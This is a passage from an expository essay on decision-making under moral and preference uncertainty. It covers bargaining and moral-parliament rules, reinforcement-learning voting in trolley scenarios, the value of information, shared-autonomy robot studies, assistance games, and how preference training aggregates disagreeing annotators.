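The remaining chance goes to the cabin in each row. A hypothesis gets more from the deal when failing to reach one would be less bad by its standards, as in bargaining between people. But it is hard to see why nature lovers' enjoyment of their own gardens should make a traveller who might want a city less likely to get the town.

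The disagreement point can also bring back the problem with irrelevant options. Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in his two views and sets the disagreement point at the lowest payoff of any application. Including the hopeless migraine project then lowers that point from 10 to −50 under the view that counts all creatures, and his choice switches from disease eradication to cash transfers, as it did under range normalisation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by using the lowest payoffs among only the options on the Pareto frontier. The marketplace theory also avoids it, because no representative would fund the project.

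Bargaining usually keeps very improbable theories from controlling the choice, but an unlucky disagreement point can remove that protection. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the traveller wants nature, and can book only the cabin or the flat. Failing to agree would be worth −10,000 if the traveller wants nature and −0.1 if they want a city. Under the nature hypothesis, both bookings are so much better than disagreement that the 10-point difference between them barely changes the expected log gain. Under the city hypothesis, the gain is about a hundred times larger with the flat than with the cabin. The rule therefore selects the flat, even though the assistant has only 1% credence that the traveller wants a city.

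Another objection is that the rule ignores risk. It takes the logarithm of each theory's average payoff, regardless of how much that payoff varies. Suppose two theories have equal credence and the disagreement point is zero. Grant A is worth 2 under one theory and 1 under the other, and a coin toss decides which theory gets the 2. Grant B always gives the 2 to the same theory. The product is 1.5 for grant A and about 1.41 for grant B, so the rule prefers A, even though A is just as one-sided as B once the coin has landed.

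For the same reason, if returns are linear, bargaining ranks splitting a charity budget no higher than tossing a weighted coin for all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the approach. In the marketplace theory, ownership breaks the tie in favour of splitting, but the representatives would be equally happy with the coin toss. Taking the logarithm of each possible result, rather than of the average, would make the coin toss score worse than splitting, but it would also override each theory's own ranking of gambles.

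The rule's verdicts can also change when an agent considers decisions together, as Jenny's two choices showed. If she tosses a coin for each, there is a one in four chance that she kills the one person and funds the homeless charity, which is close to the worst outcome under both of her theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues' advice to compare whole plans helps Jenny avoid this, but it doesn't help someone who faces an unexpected second decision a year later.

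Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected value, mainly because of the coin and the problem of joint decisions. They thought the best argument against this conclusion was that bargaining protects better against tiny credences in enormous stakes. They softened their conclusion in the later published version, where, according to Kaczmarek and colleagues, they found bargaining neither obviously superior to maximising expected value nor clearly inferior. For an assistant whose payoffs already share a scale, the earlier verdict seems right, because bargaining's chief advantage is that it doesn't need a shared scale.

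### The moral parliament

Bargaining grew out of an older proposal. According to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested in 2009 that an agent imagine a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote. They act as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes wins. The proposal did not specify how the delegates should bargain.

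The pretence stops a bare majority from taking complete control. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, a theory's delegates would have no reason to trade once they held 51% of the seats, and the parliament would act like an agent that bets. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) favours proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes really does have a 30% chance of winning. A minority then always has some influence to trade, and a majority has a reason to accept a good compromise instead of gambling.

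Suppose nature delegates hold 60 of 100 seats in the holiday example and city delegates hold 40. If everyone votes for their favourite trip, the result is a 60–40 lottery between the cabin and the flat, worth 6 to the nature party and 4 to the city party. At m = 7, both parties gain by voting for the town instead. At m = 5.5, the nature party would refuse, but the parties could agree that some nature delegates will vote for the cabin and everyone else for the town.

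Newberry and Ord also use the parliament as a general framework, in which other approaches correspond to different procedures. My Favourite Theory, for example, is a parliament in which the largest party decides everything. In My Favourite Option, delegates vote for the best option under their theory, and the option with the most votes wins. The framework makes the approaches easier to compare but doesn't show which procedure an agent should adopt.

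### Voting in trolley worlds

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built early working versions of such votes. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman used one reward function for utilitarianism, which counted everyone who came to harm, and another for deontology, which counted only harm the program itself caused. They assumed these rewards had no common scale.

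They tested the programs in four small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley moves one square per turn towards X people. The program can divert it by reaching a switch in time, but someone is standing on the side track too. In some versions, the program can push a large man in front of the trolley, and in one of those it must first lie to a guard who protects him. Another version adds a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people.

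Nash voting, the first of the two methods, is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is different from Nash bargaining. Each theory has a voter, and all voters have the same budget. On every turn, they cast votes for or against each action, and larger votes use up more of the budget. The program weights each vote by the credence in that voter's theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each voter learns to vote in the way that best serves its own theory.

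With a single trolley problem and two options, this produced two faults. The more credible theory always determined the outcome, even if the result mattered very little by that theory's standards and a huge number of people were on the main track. Neither voter had any reason to save votes, either. When each run contained two trolley problems and the voters didn't know how many people the second would involve, they learned to hold back some votes in low-stakes cases, and the programs became somewhat sensitive to stakes.

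The other fault appeared when the program had three options. These are the payoffs with ten people on the main track:

| Action | Utilitarian payoff | Deontological payoff | Variance-voting score at equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

Diverting the trolley is the obvious compromise, but apart from small artefacts of training, Nash voting never selected it. If utilitarianism has a credence of 0.55, its voter can put its whole budget behind pushing, for a weighted total of 0.55. The deontological voter has at most 0.45, whether it supports another action or votes against pushing. The utilitarian voter is therefore certain to win and has no reason to settle for its second choice. Ecoffet and Lehman also trained voters that didn't know which theory they would face.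 These sometimes chose to divert the trolley, which suggests that perfect knowledge of the opponent had helped prevent compromise.

Variance voting removes the tactics. Each theory's votes must reflect its real preferences, rescaled to a standard spread:

score(a) = Σ p(h) × (Q(a, h) − average Q under h) / σ(h)

Here Q(a, h) is the expected total payoff under theory h if the program takes action a and then continues with its shared policy. The average is over the available actions, and σ(h) measures the typical spread of the theory's payoffs. The last column of the table applies the formula to this one choice. Diverting the trolley wins at equal credences, and would win at any credence in utilitarianism between about 0.23 and 0.88.

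In the experiments, σ(h) was calculated from all the situations the program met, whether few or many people were on the track. A theory's vote could therefore be stronger than usual when more was at stake, so variance voting responded to stakes even with a single trolley and two options.

The doomsday version exposed a weakness in variance voting. Doomsday is worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, and it is never the best action under either. Making it available still widens the utilitarian spread much more than the deontological one, which weakens the utilitarian vote on everything else. In a single choice with ten people on the main track and one on the side track, the program diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. With doomsday available, that credence must be above about 0.77. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that removing dominated actions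 would solve this case, but they doubt it would work in general. Nash voting didn't have this problem.

Ecoffet and Lehman connect the trade-off to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Any voting method that involves no chance and isn't a dictatorship must sometimes choose an option that every voter thinks is worse than another, or sometimes change its choice when an irrelevant option appears. Variance voting provably avoids the first failure and suffers from the second. They suspect, but haven't proved, that Nash voting does the opposite. Nash voting was also hard to train, because the voters often failed to settle into a stable pattern.

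### Later work on morally uncertain machines

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) later questioned whether a machine should apply the same credences everywhere. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of scarce insulin in another. The insulin would save more people if the blockade lasts, but the robot lacks the time and computing power to forecast reliably whether it will. Szabo and Modgil therefore let the robot reduce its credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates the insulin room, but not the patient's room.

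Using different credences for different actions can lead the robot to choose an action that scores lower under both theories. Suppose utilitarianism and deontology both start at 0.5. For the insulin room only, the robot multiplies the utilitarian credence by 0.1 and rescales both credences to add up to 1. In a variant with invented scores, the insulin room gets 10 and the patient's room 8 under utilitarianism, and they get 2 and 1 under deontology. The insulin room's weighted score is about 2.7 and the patient's room's is 4.5, so the robot goes to the patient, although the insulin room scores higher under both theories.

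Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under a broad class of rules, including maximising expected value. They regard it as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears when the groups are combined, and don't think it is necessarily a fault. Correcting the forecast might be a more natural repair. Utilitarians already have reason to discount a benefit that may never arrive, so the robot could lower the insulin room's utilitarian score instead of the credence. It would then never choose an action that both theories ranked lower.

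Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, criticises weighting and adding more generally. One system he discusses, built by Dognin and colleagues in 2024, generates short recommendations from several moral perspectives and merges them using weights learned from similar situations. Yaacov objects that careful thought about a dilemma often changes a person's understanding of what is at stake, so weights learned in advance may apply to a misreading of the case. He proposes a system that builds and weighs arguments in ordinary language and then trains a faster system for urgent decisions. The proposal is an untested design, so it is unclear whether it would avoid the same mistakes.

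Yaacov also criticises a 2025 system by Dubey and colleagues, which scores each way of completing a task from five moral perspectives and favours the one with the highest total. The scores affect how the system completes the task but not whether to complete it at all. He gives the example of a weather balloon that would collect valuable data, but launching it from any of the available sites would destroy a village's only source of clean water. A system that compares only the sites will pick the least harmful one. It could reach the right answer by adding up scores only if "don't launch" were among its available actions.

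## Hedging while there is still time to learn

Most of the rules so far take the agent's credences as fixed. The travel assistant can't reach its client, and the rescuers can't look down the shafts. An agent that can learn more before it commits has other ways to hedge. It can ask, wait, make a choice it can undo, or start on something that will be useful whatever it learns.

### What an answer is worth

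Suppose the assistant can phone the traveller, who will say truthfully whether they want nature or a city. With the answer, it books the cabin or the flat and gets 10 either way. Without it, the best it can expect is 7 from the town if m = 7, or 6 from the cabin if m = 5.5. The call is therefore worth up to 3 points in the first case and up to 4 in the second. In general:

value of a perfect answer = Σ p(h) × max u(a, h) − max Σ p(h) × u(a, h)

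The first term is the average payoff when the agent can pick the best action for each hypothesis separately. The second is the best average payoff when it has to pick one action for all the hypotheses. The difference equals the lowest average regret of any available action.

A good compromise makes asking less valuable, because the agent has less to lose by acting without knowing what the person prefers. If calling to ask would annoy the traveller by an amount worth 3.5 points, the assistant should call when the town is dull and book the town without asking when it is pleasant.

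Imperfect answers lose their value faster when a good compromise is available. Suppose the assistant can only ask the traveller's colleague, who gives the right answer with a fixed probability:

| Chance that the answer is right | Value of asking, m = 7 | Value of asking, m = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 4 |
| 80% | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 1 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.24 |

In the last row, if the colleague says "nature", the assistant's credence in nature rises from 0.6 to 0.69. At m = 7 the assistant needs a credence above 0.7 to prefer the cabin, so it would book the town whatever the colleague said, and asking is a waste of time.

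A program that has replaced its credences with a single estimate can't make this calculation. If it treats "the traveller wants nature" as a fact, it already scores the cabin at 10, so it calculates no benefit from asking. Averaging the reward functions and then treating the average as the truth has the same effect. At m = 7, such a program would score the town at 7 both before and after the call.

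Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in reply to Armstrong, whose two-square robot never learns anything more about the reward. Shah wrote that if an agent can learn more, fixing on either the most likely reward function or the average one is almost always worse than learning first. Armstrong agreed. Suppose the robot has 100 turns, and after ten of them a person will tell it which square earns points. If it stays on the left regardless, it can expect about 50 points. If it starts on the left but moves if the person names the other square, it can expect about 94.5.

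Learning is not always worth the effort, and the person may not know the answer either. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot helping someone who chooses repeatedly among options and learns how rewarding each one is only by trying it. They point out that methods for inferring preferences from choices can fail here, because early choices partly reflect ignorance. A traveller who has never slept in a mountain cabin may sincerely ask for one and then hate it. Spending a weekend in one may reveal more about what that traveller likes than any number of questions.

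### Keeping options open

If the assistant can cancel a booking, it may do better to bet first and correct the mistake later. Suppose the traveller will reply next week, all three trips will still be free then, and changing a booking costs 2 points. At m = 7, these are the expected payoffs of reserving each trip now and changing it if necessary:

- Cabin: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 − 2) = 9.2
- Flat: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (10 − 2) = 8.8
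- Town: 10 − 2 = 8

The town was the best choice when the booking was final. It is now the worst trip to reserve, because the assistant will have to change it whatever the traveller says. The cabin is now the best because it is the trip the assistant is least likely to change.

This depends on how likely the traveller is to reply in time. If that probability is q, and the assistant otherwise keeps what it has reserved, reserving the cabin is worth 6 + 3.2q and reserving the town is worth 7 + q. The cabin is the better reservation only if q is above about 0.45. If a reply is less likely than that, the assistant should still compromise and reserve the town.

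The assistant could also book nothing until the reply arrives, for an expected value of 10 minus any loss from the delay. At m = 7, waiting for a reply that is sure to come beats booking the town immediately if the chance that everything sells out first is below 30%. At m = 5.5, the limit is 40%. A good compromise therefore also reduces the value of waiting.

The assistant may be able to start on the trip without choosing between the hypotheses. If the cabin and the flat are both near Geneva, it can buy the flight today while fares are low. The flight is part of the best possible trip under each hypothesis, whereas booking the town leads to a mediocre trip under both. An agent that is still learning needs only its next action to suit every hypothesis, and such an action is often much easier to find than a whole plan that suits them all.

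*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which also forms a chapter of Turner's thesis, describes this situation as a game in which the agent learns its true objective only after a delay. The agent does best to retain its ability to achieve a wide range of plausible objectives. Before the objective arrives, it can score each state s that it might reach by:

Σ p(h) × V(s, h), summed over all hypotheses h

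Here V(s, h) is the most the agent could still achieve from state s if hypothesis h is true. Booking a non-refundable cabin puts the assistant in a state worth 10 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. Buying only the flight leaves it in a state worth close to 10 under both.

Turner gives the example of a factory robot with a badly specified goal. If the robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can correct the goal and lose very little. If it breaks expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. Reversible early actions may also allow a program to escape the half-range limit on worst-case regret. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner proposes attainable utility preservation, a method that rewards an agent for doing its task but penalises it for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The method produced cautious but effective behaviour in small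 simulated worlds, even when the other goals were random. This suggests that an agent can preserve useful options without a good list of what people might want. But the penalty also discourages useful changes, so a developer has to decide how strong to make it.

### Waiting for confidence or helping at once

Engineers face a version of this choice in shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and a program adds its own movements. The program isn't told which object the person is reaching for, but every joystick movement gives evidence of it.

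Many systems use a method called predict-then-act, in which the program watches until it is confident about one goal and then helps the person reach it. This is still betting, with a delay to make the bet safer. But on a cluttered table, the program may not become confident until the person has nearly finished.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed helping with all the plausible goals at once, in proportion to their credences. Their program chooses the movement a with the lowest expected cost:

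Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u), summed over all goals g

Here x is the position of the arm, u is the person's current input and b(g) is the credence in goal g. Q_g is the remaining cost, such as time, if the robot makes movement a now and then does whatever is best for goal g. The program updates the credences by Bayes' theorem, treating inputs that are inefficient for a goal as evidence against it. It counts only the person's inputs as evidence. If it also counted the arm's movement, moving towards a likely goal would raise the credence in that goal without any new evidence from the person.

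Whether the program can help with several goals at once depends on where the arm is. Javdani and his co-authors illustrate this with two goals. When the hand is directly between them, no movement helps with both, so the program helps only to the extent that one goal is more probable. When the hand is further back, moving forward helps with both, even if they are equally probable.

Suppose two cups are 60 cm apart, and the hand is 40 cm short of the midpoint between them, which puts it 50 cm from each cup. Moving 10 cm straight ahead brings it about 7.6 cm closer to both. Moving 10 cm towards the left cup brings it 10 cm closer to that cup but only 1.8 cm closer to the other, an average of 5.9 cm if both cups are equally probable. Moving straight ahead is therefore the better compromise. Once the hand reaches the midpoint, moving towards either cup takes it the same distance away from the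 other, and moving forward takes it away from both. No compromise action is left, but by then the person has usually begun to steer left or right.

This method differs from planning for the mean reward, which finds one plan to follow throughout. Q_g is calculated using the best continuation for each goal separately, as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next movement. Engineers call this hindsight optimisation. Finding the best movement exactly is computationally intractable, because the program would have to plan for everything it might learn. Hindsight optimisation is fast enough to update the robot's movement 50 times a second.

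The price is that the program never acts in order to gain information. Suppose the travel assistant uses this method at m = 7. It can book a trip, phone the traveller at a cost of 1 point, or do nothing today at a cost of 0.1. It scores the options as follows:

| Action today | Score under hindsight optimisation |
|---|---|
| Book the cabin | 6 |
| Book the town | 7 |
| Phone the traveller | 9 |
| Do nothing | 9.9 |

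The program does nothing, because the formula assumes the traveller's wishes will be clear tomorrow anyway. Tomorrow it makes the same calculation and does nothing again. But phoning is the best option unless the traveller gets in touch unprompted.

The blind spot matters less for a robot arm, because the person is always moving the joystick and the program gets information from that without having to seek it. Javdani and his co-authors add that a program that did seek information might move the arm to wherever the person's next input would reveal the most, which people would probably find irritating.

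### Trials with robot arms

The 2015 paper tested the method on ten people, all with experience in robotics. They used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with the hedging method and once with a version of predict-then-act that blended the program's movements with the person's. They finished faster with the hedging method and moved the joysticks less. But they felt more in control with predict-then-act, and one participant disliked the feeling that the hedging robot had "a mind of its own". The average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (predict-then-act) to 7 (hedging), which leans towards predict-then-act, though with so few people the difference from neutral was not statistically significant.

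In the recordings, some people who liked the hedging method let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object, while people who preferred predict-then-act often pushed against the robot's movements. This may explain why their opinions differed. The formula measures the cost of reaching the goal, but the people who preferred predict-then-act also seem to have cared about how the arm got there.

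A later, larger study reversed the result. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) recruited 23 people to spear one of three bites of food using a robot arm that held a fork. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so people had to keep switching modes to position and tilt the fork. Each person tried both methods, as well as unassisted control and a fully automatic robot that chose a bite by itself.

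Predict-then-act helped for only 31% of the time. On average, it took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start helping, while people using the hedging method finished the whole task in 18.5 seconds. With hedging, people also succeeded more often and switched modes less than with predict-then-act, and they ranked it higher, although they still felt less in control.

The order of the work explains much of the difference between the studies. All three bites required the fork to point downwards, and turning it was the hardest part of the task. A program that hedged could start turning it immediately, but one that waited for confidence left the person to do it alone. In the grasping study, people needed little help at the start, and predict-then-act could help turn the hand at the end, once the object was obvious. Hedging helps most when all the goals share difficult work that comes early.

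The automatic robot bet on what the person wanted and ignored the evidence. It was the fastest of the four, but many people disliked being unable to choose, including one who had wanted the marshmallow. The hedging method had a related fault when the camera misjudged the position of a bite. The program kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it, because the right position was not among its hypotheses and averaging over them could not produce it.

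The 2017 paper also tested hedging in a team. A person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the two could not easily work on the same box at once. The hedging robot kept adjusting to the person's movements. The predict-then-act robot committed to a box once it was 50% confident about the person's next one, and a third robot followed a fixed order. Twenty-eight people took part, and the data on closeness exclude seven.

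| Measure | Hedging | Predict-then-act | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total time | 65.9 s | 60.6 s | 58.6 s |
| Time with hands closer than 8 cm | 0% | 0.44% | Not reported as an average |

People were idle for an average of 0.46 seconds with the hedging robot and 1.62 seconds with the fixed one, and hedging avoided all near-collisions. However, it was the slowest method. The other two robots planned complete, efficient movements in advance, while the hedging robot used a simpler planner that it could keep revising. Participants did not rate any method significantly higher than the others, but they gave lower ratings after a near-collision. In this task, continual adjustment made the robot safer to work beside but several seconds slower.

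These are old, small studies with simple predictors, and they gave the program a short list of goals in advance. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead proposes goals from a description of the scene, such as opening the oven or cleaning a plate. It keeps generating proposals until it estimates that a new one would have at least a 95% chance of repeating an earlier one. The system updates the list as the scene changes, and returns full control to the person if their movements fit none of the goals.

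The system then bets rather than hedges, but only lightly. It helps with the most probable goal alone, once its credence passes 0.8, and combines its movement with the person's:

movement = 0.1 × robot's movement + 0.9 × person's movement

It also caps its credence in any goal at 0.95. Because the person can easily overrule such weak assistance, a wrong guess does little harm. In a study with 12 people, 11 preferred this system to unassisted control and two recent alternatives. Success rates and total times were similar to those with unassisted control, but people spent less of that time steering. Fu and colleagues didn't compare it with a program that hedges across the proposed goals, so the study doesn't show which is better. It shows that users can find betting acceptable when the bet is small and easy to reverse.

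### Assistance games

An assistance game treats the person and the machine as two players on the same side. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game in which both players receive the person's reward, but the robot doesn't initially know what that reward is. Writing θ for the person's goal, the players try to maximise the expected value of:

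Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_t, b_t; θ), summed over all time steps t

Here s_t is the state of the world, a_t and b_t are the person's and the robot's actions, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Asking a question, waiting, and taking a useful first step are all actions in this game. The robot should ask when the answer is likely to improve its later actions enough to outweigh the reward lost by asking.

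A system that first learns a reward function and then acts on it has to stop learning before it knows which details its plan will depend on. In an assistance game, the system can keep learning while it acts. The travel assistant can buy the flight, wait for a reply about the destination, and ask about restaurants only if the traveller chooses the city. In a 2020 comparison of the two approaches, Rohin Shah and colleagues showed that once how the person behaves is fixed, finding the robot's best strategy is an ordinary problem of planning with hidden information. Such problems can still be extremely hard to solve.

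For years, researchers solved only examples with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved a much larger one, in which a program helps someone build a house in the game Minecraft. The person can see a plan of the house but the program can't, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

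PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Its best version built 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses those estimates to plan. With a simulated partner, it had these results:

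| Assistance | Partner's actions | Share of the house completed | Share built by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27% |

Digging a foundation, like turning the fork in the feeding study, requires very little knowledge of what the person wants, so the program can start as soon as the person has marked the outline of the house. Final decorations require much more knowledge. The program also learns from corrections. If it builds the walls too high and the person removes one block, it works out the right height and removes the other extra blocks itself.

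AssistanceZero also helped real people. Each participant built the same house several times, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for a program trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. This is good evidence that a program can act usefully under enormous uncertainty about the goal. But Minecraft players can easily undo a misplaced block, and an assistant whose actions are harder to reverse would have to be more cautious.

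Learning what a person wants depends on interpreting their behaviour correctly. *AvE* (2020) notes that inferring goals can fail when the model of the person is wrong or the true goal is not among those considered. It proposes instead to increase the person's ability to influence their surroundings, which is another way of keeping options open. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a seemingly sensible interpretation can leave a person unable to correct a robot.

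In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The person may want shape A, which needs two more blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if building alone. Someone who wants A would then always place a block at the side, while someone who wants B would do so half the time. If the robot's initial credence in A is b, then after seeing a block placed at the side it is:

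b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

For b = 0.2, this is only a third, so the robot places its block on top and completes shape B. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot places one at the side and again completes shape B. Whenever b is below one third, someone who wants A has no move that prevents this. The robot's calculation is correct for a person working alone, but this person knows the robot is watching.

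Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wants B loses nothing by placing the top block first, and doing so avoids confusion. A block at the side then signals A, and the robot completes the right shape however small b was. They prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result when every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. Real people may not signal so carefully, and many tasks have more goals than signals of this kind. The robot in the example also can't wait a turn. If it could, the person could place a second block at the side and make the goal obvious without any agreed signal.

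The recent paper *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated game in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. It measures the assistant's losses by assistance regret, the gap between what the pair achieves over time and what the best joint strategy in hindsight would have achieved. This standard is demanding because it also counts what the pair loses when the person acts in a way that the assistant can't yet interpret.

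### Language models and unclear requests

A language model that receives an ambiguous request can guess what the person means, ask, or answer under several interpretations. Answering under several interpretations is a compromise action, and in conversation it often has very little downside. If someone asks for the population of Georgia, the model can give figures for both the country and the US state in two short sentences. On the scale of the holiday example, that reply might score 9.5 under either reading, so a clarifying question would add at most half a point. If the person asks for a 20-page report on Georgia, covering both places is a poor compromise and a clarifying question is worth much more. An agent that is about to delete files or make a payment may have no way to cover both readings at all.

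Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training on people's choices between single replies discourages models from asking questions, because a question's benefit comes only in later turns, which someone judging one reply doesn't see. They don't measure this effect in language models, and developers can train on whole conversations instead. But the argument fits the travel-planning tests in the first section, where models seldom drew out users' wishes by asking.

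They suggest training language models in an assistance game. One model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would chat with it, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Clarifying questions would then earn credit by leading to better results. How well this worked would depend on how closely the simulated person resembled real people, particularly those who give vague answers or lose patience.

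Moral dilemmas provide some evidence about whether models express uncertainty when they have it, or at least when people do. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked models to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model answered 14 such questions 60 times over, and the researchers compared the answers with those of human participants:

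| Respondents | Share of answers that went against the majority choice |
|---|---|
| Humans | 17.31% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most varied model | 6.19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.57% |
| GPT-4o | 2.98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, the least varied model | 0.24% |

These figures alone don't show that the models were overconfident. The human answers came from many people, whereas each model's answers came from repeated runs of one system. The variation in the human answers may therefore reflect disagreement among people who were each quite sure of their own view, as may the 60–40 split in the travellers' recorded choices.

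A more direct test gave the models a way to express indecision, such as choosing to flip a coin. People used such options much more often than the models, which nearly always chose a patient. Additional training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but didn't fully match the human pattern. Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, so the exact rates may no longer apply. Still, the result shows that a model given the option to abstain won't necessarily use it.

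Flipping a coin may be a fair way to choose between two patients, as it might be for the coach party. When a model only advises a hospital, expressing indecision also alerts the doctors that the choice depends on a contested value judgement, while they still have time to discuss it.

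## Training one model for people who want different things

The people in the kidney study disagreed with one another. Developers who train a language model on human judgements usually face the same kind of disagreement, often with no record of who gave which answer, and they still have to produce one model for everybody.

The standard method starts with comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y) so that:

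P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving the language model too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and adjusts the language model until the shifts in its own probabilities explain the annotators' choices.

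Both methods assume that all annotators share one set of scores. Suppose 60% of them firmly prefer a long summary and 40% firmly prefer a short one. The best-fitting scores put the long summary 0.4 points ahead, as if every annotator had a slight, inconsistent preference for the long one.

### Training follows the Borda count

MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule for moral theories that only rank options. Preference training applies much the same rule to annotators. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that, with enough data, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for reward models that can assign any score to each response. When such a model fits the data as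 well as possible, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

Now add a medium-length summary that both groups rank second. Let p be the majority's share, and count how many of the other two summaries each one beats:

| Summary | Beaten in the majority's ranking | Beaten in the minority's ranking | Average |
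|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 0 | 2p |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 2 | 2(1 − p) |

The long summary wins whenever p is above one half, however good the medium one is. Suppose everyone values the medium summary at 9.9 out of 10, while 51% of people value the long one at 10 and the rest value it at 0. The medium summary averages 9.9 and the long one 5.1, but training on firm choices still favours the long summary, by 1.02 to 1. Showing annotators some summaries more often than others doesn't help, because when two groups have exactly opposite rankings, the majority's favourite always has the highest win rate.

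The compromise can win if annotators are less decisive. Suppose 60% of people value the three summaries at 1, m and 0 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the other 40% value them in reverse, so that each person picks their favourite over their least favourite only 73% of the time. At m = 0.7, the medium summary wins with a score of 1.09 to the long one's 1.02. At m = 0.55, it loses, 1.02 to 1.06. Ranking by expected value produces the same winners, because the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly straight for small differences, which makes how often people choose a response roughly proportional to how much they prefer it.

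Adding a third group can make a poor compromise win under the Borda rule. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which three equal groups judge summaries. The first group values short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, the second at 4, 1 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. The medium summary has the lowest average value, 1 against 1.33 for each of the others, but the highest Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses, and mention the classic complaint that it rewards bland ones. Both descriptions fit this example, but not the one with two opposed groups.

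With more than two exactly opposed groups, or with noisy choices, the mix of responses in the data can also change the result. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* tests this on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, using rewards estimated from people's answers. Changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. On a question about buying an electric car, the Borda count favours an option that each political group ranks only second or third.

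### What anonymous answers leave out

The developer can't fix this by calculating the average reward from the same data. Suppose 60% of annotators firmly prefer the long summary to the short one and 40% firmly prefer the reverse. The long summary has the higher average reward if everyone cares equally, but the short one does if the minority cares ten times as much, and the recorded choices are the same in both cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that the problem remains under any continuous model of how people choose, so noise in people's answers doesn't remove it in general.

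Halpern and colleagues report how much this can reduce average welfare. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let η measure how consistently annotators pick the response they value more. For large η, the best policy's average welfare can be at least about η times that of the policy that follows the Borda count. No method that takes one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback reaches that limit by choosing the policy with the best worst-case win rate against any rival policy. That worst case is over rival policies, not groups of people, so with the two opposed groups this method also picks the long summary, which most people prefer to each of the others.

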